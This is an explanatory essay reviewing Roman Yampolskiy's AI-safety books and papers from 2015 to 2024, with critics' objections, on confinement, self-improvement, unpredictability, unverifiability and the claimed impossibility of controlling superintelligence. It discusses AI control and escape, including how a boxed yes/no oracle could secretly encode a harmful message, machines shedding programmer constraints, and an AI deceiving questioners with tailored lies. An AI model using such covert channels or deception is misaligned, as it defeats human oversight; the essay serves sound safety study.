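# Roman Yampolskiy's books on AI safety, 2015 to 2024: from safety engineering to the claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled

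## The 2015 book: safe superintelligence as an engineering problem

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville in Kentucky who studies whether people can keep very capable artificial intelligence (AI) safe. He came to the question from computer security. His 2008 doctorate from the University at Buffalo was on intrusion detection and behavioural biometrics, which means recognising computer users and catching impostors by how they behave. He joined Louisville the same year and founded its Cybersecurity Lab.

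Yampolskiy proposed ways to make advanced AI safer in *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* (2015). He later edited the collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018). In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argued that nobody can control a superintelligence.

A few terms recur in all the books. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in practically every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals match what people want. The control problem is, in Yampolskiy's wording, how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Alignment and control overlap, but one is possible without the other, since people might control a machine whose goals are bad or be unable to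 control one whose goals are good.

Yampolskiy "literally coined the term" AI safety, according to the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), he says he came up with "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", or "AI Safety" for short, in 2010 and presented the idea at a conference in 2011. (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is evidently made up as a joke.) He allows that somebody may have used the phrase informally before him, and a footnote cites a 1995 article with "Safe AI" in its title.

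### Measuring a mind

The 2015 book has ten chapters, several of them reworked from earlier papers, and runs to a little over 200 pages. Yampolskiy starts by asking how anyone would know that a machine had reached human-level intelligence. His answer is a theory of "AI-completeness", which he models on NP-completeness in computer science. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a certain large class of problems and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for solving that one problem would then give a fast method for solving all of them. Yampolskiy applies the same idea to the problems that human intelligence can solve. An AI-complete problem is one into which all the others can be translated, so a machine able to solve it could solve the rest too.

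His first example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The judge can type in a story and ask for a summary, so a machine that reliably passes the test must be able to summarise stories. The judge can test translation and arithmetic in the same way. The argument works only if there is no limit on what the judge may ask, or for how long. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list a chatbot that convinced 33% of its judges in a restricted version of the test in 2014, but nobody would call that chatbot a general intelligence.

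The second chapter, on the space of possible minds, treats minds as software. Because infinitely many programs could be written, infinitely many minds are possible, and human minds are a small part of them. Yampolskiy proposed a new field, "intellectology", to study the rest. This matters for safety because it undermines the assumption that any sufficiently intelligent system will be more or less like a person.

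### Can a program keep improving itself?

In the book, Yampolskiy classes programming as "AI-hard", meaning at least as difficult as the AI-complete problems. A machine that could program as well as its makers could presumably work on its own program. It might then redesign itself repeatedly to become more capable, a process called recursive self-improvement. The book's chapter on the limits of this process has the same section headings as Yampolskiy's paper *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which sets out the argument at length.

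Much software modifies itself without improving, such as computer viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Other programs do improve themselves, but with diminishing returns. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs, run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it stops getting faster. A recursively self-improving system would instead have to get "better at getting better" by repeatedly replacing its basic method with a superior one. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example and called the idea purely theoretical.

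The philosopher David Chalmers had given the best-known argument that it could work. If one AI can build a slightly more capable AI, and that one can do the same, then after enough generations the result is a superintelligence. This holds only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next generation. Yampolskiy collects reasons to doubt that it does:

- Physics limits how much computation any quantity of matter can perform.
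- Some problems leave no room for more intelligence. A program that already plays perfect checkers cannot play better, and other problems have no solution at any level of intelligence.
- It may be unclear what counts as an improvement. If the new version is better at chess and worse at poker, somebody has to decide whether to keep it, and the system doing the deciding must test an intelligence above its own.
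- Small errors that do no harm at first can pile up from one version to the next, much as mutations do.
- By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot establish its own soundness. A program that reasons within such a system therefore has trouble certifying that its successor will reason reliably and keep the original goal.

He also reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th version, meaning the length of its shortest description, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. The first program and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th version, and writing down *n* takes only about log *n* digits. Yampolskiy concludes that very little knowledge gain is possible in practice. That seems too strong, because a program with a short description can still be very skilled. For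 example, a compact program can become formidable at a game by playing against itself for long enough.

Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program that cannot solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was one of the program's own steps, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. But this works only if "could" covers everything the program might eventually become, and in that sense a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. The proof doesn't rule out the case that people worry about, in which a weak machine rewrites itself into a strong one.

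Yampolskiy concludes that self-improvement has upper limits, but that present technology is probably very far below them and a machine that reached them would still look superintelligent to us. The limits are therefore not much of a safeguard. Self-improvement would also undermine safety proofs, because a proof applies to one particular piece of source code and a self-improving system keeps replacing its code. Yampolskiy suspects that proving a slightly altered program safe would be easier than starting afresh. He also expects a system that grows more rational to remove the constraints its programmers gave it, as a person might shed a prejudice.

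### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

By 2015 many academics were already working on the morals of machines. Yampolskiy opens his chapter on safety engineering with a list of their subfields, including machine ethics, roboethics, cyborg ethics and robot rights. He thinks most of this work is misdirected. In a paper he presented in 2011, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, he calls it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights. He wants a science of safety engineering that treats AI safety as a technical and security discipline instead of a branch of ethics.

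One reason is that human values are inconsistent and change over time, so a programmer has no fixed set of values to program. Another is that a powerful machine might take a moral theory literally. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) gives the example of a machine built to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, which might alter people's brains so that they wanted things that were easy to supply. Yampolskiy called the general worry the "Singularity Paradox". In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he wrote that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense".

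As a test of the engineering programme, Yampolskiy challenges researchers to build systems "capable of proving that they are in fact safe", with a proof that continues to hold through recursive self-improvement. The test is valuable because it is definite, but his own chapter on self-improvement gives reasons to think such a proof is unobtainable. He took up this difficulty in his later papers on verification.

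Treating AI safety as engineering does not remove the ethical questions. Sotala and Yampolskiy define AGI safety as the problem of ensuring that AGIs respect human values, or some idealised version of them. Someone must specify those values before an engineer can prove that a machine respects them. Yampolskiy seems to accept at least part of this, since he also writes that scientific work should supplement the philosophical discussion. That position is milder than his titles suggest.

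### Confinement, and what the book promises about control

Yampolskiy's early work is most closely associated with confinement, or boxing, which means running an AI in a restricted environment so that it can affect little outside it. The idea predates his work. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested in 1986 that people could confine advanced machines and study their outputs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described an "oracle" that would only answer questions, and Chalmers proposed keeping AI systems in simulated worlds until researchers understood how they tended to behave.

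These ideas are all meant to let people learn something before it is too late to act on it. A confined system could be of some use while people watched it, and a mistake in its design would do less damage. Yampolskiy's chapter contains both a critique of confinement and a reply to the critics. Sotala and Yampolskiy count confinement, along with regulation, among the promising responses for the medium term. For the long term they prefer approaches that shape the AI itself, such as having it learn human values.

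That division of labour helps reconcile two claims on Routledge's page for *Artificial Superintelligence*. The page advertises "solutions" for ensuring safe and secure confinement, and the chapter title includes "(and Solution)". The next item on the page is why humanity's long-term prospects of remaining the dominant species are "not great". Both claims can be true if confinement is a way of gaining time.

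Yampolskiy's closing chapter is titled "Controlling the Impact of Future Superintelligence", and its last section is "Can the Problem Be Avoided?" His plainest answer from this period is in the 2016 paper. "We do not foresee a permanent, 100% safe option," Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write, adding that confinement and safety engineering can at best delay the full outbreak of problems. A footnote attributes parts of the paper to the book and other parts to a magazine article and comments Yampolskiy had posted online, without identifying which parts came from which source. The wording is therefore firm evidence of what he thought in 2016 but only suggests what he had written a year earlier.

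The paper is more pessimistic than the book's advertising. It argues that all the steps toward a friendly AI are "simply impossible", and the first reason it gives is again that human values keep changing. Even if the values were fixed, nobody could know that a self-modifying intelligence greater than ours would keep to them. At best, people could build a system that is probably safe.

Yampolskiy's central argument is that "probably safe", the standard engineers usually accept, is not good enough for superintelligence. When ordinary computer security fails, somebody loses money or privacy and the defenders try again. A single failure with a superintelligence could kill everyone, so no attack on its safeguards can be allowed to succeed. The paper then offers a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually fails. The theorem rests on a long list of picked locks, prison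 escapes and hacked computers, not a mathematical proof. It comes with the advice that anyone whose system has not failed should "just wait longer", so no evidence could contradict it. The history gives good grounds for pessimism, but it cannot show that a failure must come within any particular period or that it must be fatal.

A more interesting argument in the paper is that giving a machine human values would not guarantee its safety. People already have human values, and they still lie, steal and kill, despite millennia of laws, religion and education. The comparison between people and machines has a weakness, which the paper partly concedes. Changing a person's design through DNA is much harder than changing source code, so a programmer has options that parents and legislators never had.

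At this stage, Yampolskiy did not think a ban would work, because hardware was getting cheaper and he thought the first AGI might be built in someone's garage. He held that narrow AI, built for a single domain, could supply most of the benefits people wanted. He also allowed that AGI might prove impossible to build, that the first one might happen to be neutral towards humans, or that researchers might see the danger and hold back, as they had for a time with human cloning.

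### Reviews

The two independent reviews disagree about almost everything. J. Beidler of the University of Scranton reviewed the book in the library magazine *CHOICE* in March 2016. In the extract that Routledge reprints, Beidler "highly recommended" it to readers from advanced undergraduates to professionals. Beidler liked the extensive references and the attempt to measure progress in AI by analogy with computational complexity. Beidler also thought that the ninth chapter, a theory of efficiency meant to cover information, computation and intelligence, tied the book together well.

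Peter McCluskey (2015), a stock-market speculator who reviewed *Artificial Superintelligence* on his *Bayesian Investor Blog* that August, found it a "strange book" with some entertainment value. He complained that Yampolskiy had not adapted the separately published papers to fit together, and that sentences from one chapter seemed to reappear in another. He also doubted that Yampolskiy had much experience writing useful code, citing a prediction, which appears in the self-improvement paper too, that AIs will shrink their source code to run faster. McCluskey is right to object to that prediction, because programmers often make a program longer to speed it up, for instance by storing a table of answers so that the machine need not work them out each time.

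McCluskey also criticized some of the safety proposals. He could not see how "convincing robots to worship humans as gods" differed from existing plans for a friendly AI, and he wondered what such robots would do if they noticed contradictions in their picture of human nature. He dismissed outright the hope that AIs might need humans' psychokinetic powers. He thought the chapter on how an inventor could prove ownership of a superintelligence without revealing its secrets was a cute game, far removed from ensuring that the superintelligence did not destroy the world. These objections are to particular ideas and mostly do not bear on the case for safety engineering.

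Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so the praise on the publisher's page is a different kind of evidence. There, the writer Calum Chace welcomes the book's preference for engineering over ethics, and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University tells serious students to consider its recommendations. Another endorsement, which likens Yampolskiy to the hero of the *Terminator* films, comes from the introduction to a podcast interview with him, Danaylov's *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund Yampolskiy's research, calls the book "an excellent resource" in the *Artificial Superintelligence* entry of its online book guide. McCluskey advised reading other authors on the subject first. Beidler, though enthusiastic, suggested that readers might also want to consult Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

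## The 2018 collection, and the papers on prediction, explanation and verification

Yampolskiy's next book, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), was a collection of 28 chapters by 46 other authors. He edited it and wrote the introduction. The first eleven chapters, under the heading "Concerns of Luminaries", had appeared elsewhere between 2000 and 2017. The other seventeen, under "Responses of Scholars", were new.

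The luminaries begin with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a magazine essay from 2000, Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to weapons of mass destruction and proposed that people give up developing these technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replies in the second chapter that defences will develop too. He also writes that "Intelligence is inherently impossible to control" (quoted in Trazzi, 2018, *Book review: AI safety and security*). This is close to the thesis of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, but Kurzweil is hopeful. He expects the machines to reflect the values of their societies, so he advises fostering good values now.

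Most of the contributors treat control as a problem to work on. Eric Drexler's chapter is about getting useful work out of a superintelligence without giving it the far-reaching goals that would make it dangerous. A translation program, by comparison, is built only to produce the next sentence. Drexler intends the approach to be temporary. It would give researchers more time and let them use very capable AI to look for a lasting solution.

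Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, returns to confinement in his chapter. He asks whether a hostile AI could send people a harmful message if it may only answer yes or no and its keepers reset it after every question. The resets erase its memory, so it cannot spell the message out one digit at a time. It could answer yes with a fixed probability whose binary digits encode the message, but its readers would have to estimate that probability from the share of yes answers, and each further digit takes about four times as many questions. A message of 100 binary digits would need something like 10^60 questions. A much faster method is to sort all possible questions into types and give every question of one type the same answer, so that each type carries a digit. Trazzi objects that both methods seem to need readers who know the code and want to read the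 message.

David Jilk's chapter shows that no single procedure can check, for every agent and every set of rules, whether the agent will always obey the rules. This is an impossibility result, a proof that no method can do a stated thing under stated conditions. Yampolskiy was collecting such results himself by then.

According to J. Beidler, who also reviewed the previous book, Yampolskiy's preface to this one tells the history of AI with a focus on its failures and how people might have prevented them. Yampolskiy was more pessimistic about prevention in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (November 2018), which repeats his 2016 argument that every safeguard eventually fails.

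### The claim to be first, and the reviews

The publisher, CRC Press, calls the collection the first edited volume on the challenges of building safe and secure advanced machine intelligence. Two years earlier, it had published *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller and also presented as the first collection "dedicated to examining the risks of AI". The two claims are hard to reconcile, because Müller's book covers remedies as well as risks. It proposes ways to make AI beneficial and then criticizes them, and it includes a chapter by Yampolskiy on protecting the goals of an intelligent agent from tampering.

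The publisher makes a narrower claim in its description of *Artificial intelligence safety and security* in the WorldCat library catalogue, saying that no similar book concentrates on the technical side from the point of view of computer science. Even this is doubtful, since papers in Müller's book had appeared in a journal of experimental and theoretical AI. Yampolskiy's collection does have more than twice as many chapters as Müller's. It also covers the security of present-day systems, with chapters on images that fool classifiers and on a widely used robot operating system that has no security by default.

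Peter McCluskey, who had found the 2015 book strange, reviewed this one in a blog post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018). He thought Drexler's chapter was likely the most important, though "frustratingly cryptic", and that Drexler's approach was worth trying even at a 50% chance of success, because the attempt carries little risk. He was harder on the book as a whole. He wrote that half the papers showed about as much agreement on the subject as medieval peasants would if asked about airplane safety, and he saw few signs that many contributors had read one another, let alone that the scholars were responding to the luminaries.

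Other readers found the collection more unified. *International Affairs*, in an extract that the publisher reprints, called the contributions "well integrated", and Trazzi was pleased by how often the later luminaries cite the earlier ones. McCluskey's complaint is fair for the second half, where a chapter on voting theory appears near one on encrypting messages between robots, but the publisher says that readers can take the chapters in any order.

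Andro Pavuna reviewed *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* in the Croatian journal *Međunarodne studije* in 2019 and saw its variety as a strength. He thought it bold of Yampolskiy to include so many people from the social sciences and humanities, and called the book a good start, though he found that some chapters verge on science fiction. He also noted that very few contributors discuss how near superintelligence is, and that their estimates range from 2020 to several centuries away.

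Two of the friendliest reviewers had ties to the book or its editor. Häggström predicts in *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018) that the book will become essential reading, but he admits that he has a vested interest and that the chapters vary in quality. Trazzi, the other reviewer, wrote a paper with Yampolskiy the same year.

Yampolskiy was still proposing remedies in 2018. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest deliberately limiting a machine so that it does a task no better than a person. They would slow down its access to memory and allow it less than 10 gigabytes of storage, too little to hold the text of the English Wikipedia, which takes up about 12. They would also give it human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, might spoil its plans for a takeover.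 They concede that a machine this constrained might not be generally intelligent, and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design.

### Unpredictability

Meanwhile, Yampolskiy was writing the papers whose subjects became chapters 2 to 4 of *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. In each paper, he argues that there is something people cannot do with a sufficiently advanced AI.

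Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even when we know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
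4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

This proves at most that nobody can predict all of its decisions. Any adult could foresee a superintelligence's moves in noughts and crosses, for example. The third step is also doubtful, because someone could predict a program's output without matching its intelligence, by first running an exact copy on the same inputs. That may be impractical or dangerous with a superintelligence, but the proof does not exclude it.

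The larger weakness is that unpredictable actions can have predictable outcomes, and for safety people mostly care about the outcome. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can predict with great confidence who will win. Yampolskiy recognizes this. He gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whose developers did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

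Yampolskiy replies that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. This is a good point, and it shows a limit of the chess comparison. The rules of chess restrict what can happen on the way to checkmate, so the loser suffers no harm beyond losing the game. A machine told to cure a disease has no such rules unless someone supplies them, so we might correctly predict that it will find the cure without foreseeing what it does to people along the way. The chess prediction also depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win, whereas we may not know an advanced AI's goal.

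So the argument supports caution more than despair, and Yampolskiy drew roughly that conclusion in 2019. He wrote that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible forever, but that we can still strive for "Safer AI" because we can make some predictions about the systems we design. He repeated the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) to support a much stronger claim.

### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

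Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that people who cannot predict a machine's decisions will also fail, in two ways, if they ask it to explain them afterwards. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

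He gives the example of a neural network that decides whether to approve a mortgage based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Reporting all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless to the applicant. The applicant would understand an explanation that named only the two most important facts, but it would leave out the other 98, which also contributed and might have changed the result.

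Yampolskiy generalizes the point by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shrinks a file without discarding information. A useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model but still contain everything relevant. No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* binary digits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so at least one has no shorter string left to represent it. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

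The counting argument is correct, but it shows only that *some* strings are incompressible, typically random ones. A trained network is not random. It performs well on new cases because it has learned regularities, which also make compression possible. Finding out whether the decisions people care about are incompressible requires studying actual systems. Yampolskiy also considers a machine that makes only decisions it can explain, but he advises against it because those decisions would not be the best available. This objection doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, and many people would accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for knowing the reasons.

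Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility partly by analogy. A parent asked by a five-year-old where babies come from gives a simplified or untrue answer, and he thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a child. He also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But a proof that a decision was right is different from an account of how the machine reached it. A chess program may sacrifice its queen without a proof that the move wins, and its programmers can still trace the calculation that selected the move. Yampolskiy grants that the correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about.

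Both definitions depend heavily on the demand for 100% accuracy. By that standard nobody can explain why a bridge stands up, because every engineer's explanation leaves out the atoms. An incomplete explanation is dangerous when it leaves out something important, and Yampolskiy worries about this because an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the person asking. The natural remedy is to examine the machine directly instead of relying on what it says.

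Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Where they succeed, they weaken Yampolskiy's premise that an exact report of a network "elucidates nothing". Their success would not refute his thesis, because someone who knows what each part does may still be unable to follow millions of parts acting together. But a safety inspector looking for signs of deception might not need total accuracy.

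### Unverifiability

The remaining hope is to prove in advance that a machine is safe, as Yampolskiy had challenged researchers to do in his early work. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he explains why he no longer expects certainty from such a proof. A verifier is a mathematician, a community of mathematicians, a program, or anyone or anything else that checks a proof step by step. Unverifiability is the limit on what this checking can establish, and he applies it to mathematics, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents.

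The argument rests on an infinite regress. A verifier can make mistakes, so it needs a second verifier, which needs a third, and so on. Having a program check itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug could make it certify itself as correct. In practice the chain usually ends with a human, whose mind nobody knows how to verify. Confidence can therefore approach 100% but never reach it. Since checking software is a form of checking proofs, the same holds for programs, including AI.

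All of this is true, but it applies equally to pocket calculators, and we can't use an argument that makes everything unverifiable to decide which machines to worry about. Yampolskiy also concedes that probabilistic checking should provide as much assurance "as we are willing to pay for". Even a few checkers can provide a lot of assurance if their mistakes are independent. If each misses one error in a hundred, three together miss only one in a million, though they miss far more if they tend to overlook the same errors.

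Deciding what to prove is a more serious difficulty, though Yampolskiy mentions it only in passing. A proof shows that a program meets its specification in the circumstances the specification describes. He quotes the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who doubt that anyone can even list the features of the environment that matter to an AI system, let alone model everything the environment might do. A flawless proof based on the wrong environment would give little assurance about how the system behaves in the real one, and adding more verifiers would not help.

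The same paper contains an early version of Yampolskiy's later thesis. He proposes a trade-off between capability and control, in which the more generally intelligent a system is, the less likely people are to be able to predict, control or verify it. He compares this to other trade-offs between desirable things, such as knowing both a particle's exact position and its exact momentum in quantum mechanics. He doesn't derive his trade-off, whereas physicists can derive the quantum one and calculate its exact size.

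## The 2024 book: the argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, is 264 pages long and has 13 chapters. After an introduction, he returns to prediction, explanation and verification in chapters 2 to 4. Chapter 5 is on "unownability" and chapter 6, "Uncontrollability", contains the main argument. Chapters 7 and 8 are about how AI becomes dangerous and about accidents. The last five cover machine personhood, consciousness, "personal universes", the difference between human intelligence and AGI, and scepticism about the risks.

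The argument of chapter 6 first appeared in 2020 in *On Controllability of AI*, and then in a journal in 2022 as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. The publisher announced the book in *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, which quotes several passages that match the journal version almost word for word, so the paper is a good guide to the chapter.

Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. But even if nobody could control such a machine, people might still control a weaker one, or one that cannot rewrite itself. He accepts this for simple programs, calling one that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between to future work. He thinks, however, that people will eventually have to face the hardest case as technology advances.

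### Four kinds of control

Imagine that a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!" Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how the car behaves:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
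- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He sets out to prove that none of the four can give people both safety and control with 100% certainty.

He argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". In it, a person gives the machine the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. He concludes that the machine is uncontrolled either way.

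This proves that no machine can obey every possible order, but control doesn't require that. A driver is still in control of a car that can't turn left and right at the same time. The machine could report that the order makes no sense and wait for another. Yampolskiy's own car example raises a better objection to explicit control, since a car that stops dead on a highway when ordered to could kill people.

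In discussing delegated control, Yampolskiy criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which a superintelligence would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yampolskiy calls present humanity H0 and the extrapolated version H10000000. He argues that H0 would not accept the values of H10000000, so the machine would have to force those values on people or replace those people with others who already held them. He adds that H10000000 might even decide that nobody should have children, and die out.

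He is right that people are not in control under this arrangement, but that follows from his definition of delegated control. His claim that it must also be unsafe assumes that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours to be useful, which seems wrong. A ship's navigator can share the captain's wish to reach port and still be useful, because the navigator knows the way. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to replace present people, and better-informed people might well want the machine to leave their predecessors alone. The proposal is still risky, as Yampolskiy worries, because nobody can check in advance what the extrapolated wishes would be, but that doesn't make it contradictory.

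That leaves implicit and aligned control, the two kinds that most people would want. Yampolskiy covers them in a single sentence, saying that they fall between the two extremes and trade control against safety without guaranteeing either. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," he writes. He adds a graph on which a system's autonomy rises and human control falls as the system becomes more capable, but he doesn't derive the curves from anything.

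This is the weakest step in the argument. Problems at two extremes don't show that everything between them fails, and the car example suggests that something between them can work. The car that pulls over to the shoulder is safer than the one that stops in traffic, and the passenger still gets what they asked for. Yampolskiy also concedes that people could find an equilibrium, giving up some capability for some control. Many safety researchers would be delighted with the resulting system, which he says could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

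Yampolskiy also argues that an AI that obeys malicious users is unsafe, while one that refuses them takes away everyone else's freedom to use it as they see fit. But people can control a technology collectively without letting every individual do anything with it. Airliners, for example, remain under human control even though passengers can't enter the cockpit.

In 2022 Karl von Wendt and Remmelt Ellen summarised the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. The leading commenter accepted that controlling a superintelligence raises severe problems but denied that the arguments prove anything about impossibility. The commenter thought they relied mainly on unusual meanings of words, and called the treatment of the middle cases "just lazy writing". The criticism is harsh but mostly correct. In feedback below the summary, Linda Linsefors said that von Wendt and Ellen had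 highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the most important ones, such as its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

### Rice's theorem and the arbitrary program

The survey covers more than a dozen subjects, from control theory to astronomy. Its most relevant result is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Yampolskiy calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible". Non-triviality doesn't come in degrees, but safety is a non-trivial property, so no automatic test can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

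Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gives a short program that shows why, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021):

```
def program(input):
    program2(input)
    unsafe_function()
```

The program first runs a second program, `program2`, which we can assume is harmless in itself, and runs the unsafe function only if `program2` finishes. A perfect safety checker would report that the whole program is unsafe if `program2` eventually halts, and safe if it runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so a perfect safety checker cannot exist.

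CSER was replying to Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, not to Yampolskiy. In a paper, they had used this reasoning to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. CSER answered that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for *arbitrary* programs, whereas engineers verify *particular* ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself. CSER replied that its designers could build it not to. CSER did not claim that AI would be easy to predict in practice, and it regarded the unintended consequences of complex programs as a great potential source of risk.

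Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe one way to build a safe program. Their method starts with a model that always finishes its computation and adds a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a dummy output that the judge approves, so its final output is always one the judge approves, whatever the model produces. The judge is hard to write because nobody knows how to express human values as a function. The guarantee can also fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

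Yampolskiy notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs, not for particular ones. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that our task is not to control a machine that has arrived from outer space. He grants that this is correct in theory, but says we will probably face an arbitrary AI in practice, because people who don't care about safety will build the first one.

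He supports this with an estimate. The main event at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, may attract more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there may have up to 100. So about 1% of researchers work on safety. If each of them is 10 times as productive as other researchers, the chance that they build the first AGI is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. That leaves a 91% chance that the first AGI won't have been designed for safety from the start.

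The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. The factor of ten is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a factor of 100 the chance would be about 50%, and with no advantage it would be 1%. Counting conference attendees also assumes that an individual researcher will build AGI and that chance decides which one. But organisations build large AI systems, and a small safety team might influence everything its organisation makes, or nothing.

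A bigger problem is that "not designed for safety" and "arbitrary" mean different things. Rice's 1953 theorem is about a procedure that must work on every program. An AI made by careless people is still one particular program, which somebody may be able to verify, and careful people might build a neural network too complicated for anyone to verify. So even if the 91% were accurate, it would not be the probability that Rice's theorem prevents us from checking the first AGI. Yampolskiy's practical worry is still reasonable, since developers may well release a powerful system without any proof of its safety. But that worry is about developers' incentives and habits, and the theorem adds little to it.

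### Machines that rewrite themselves

The best recent argument on Yampolskiy's side concerns self-modification. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) credits Yampolskiy with the term "unverifiability" and tries to define it precisely. He accepts that an algorithm can in principle verify one fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long. But he proves that no general algorithm can tell from a system's present safety whether it will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

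*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a concrete example of the difficulty. It constructs a proposed new version of a program that consults the test meant to judge it and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the new version is bad if the test accepts it and good if the test rejects it.

These results again concern tests that must give the right answer in every case. A cautious test could accept only the changes it can prove safe. It would refuse some safe ones, since no finite set of rules will approve everything that is safe, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates. But refusing a safe program makes the system less useful without making it more dangerous. People could also check safety over a limited period. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), this is efficient, although nobody can certify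 an agent's safety over an unlimited future.

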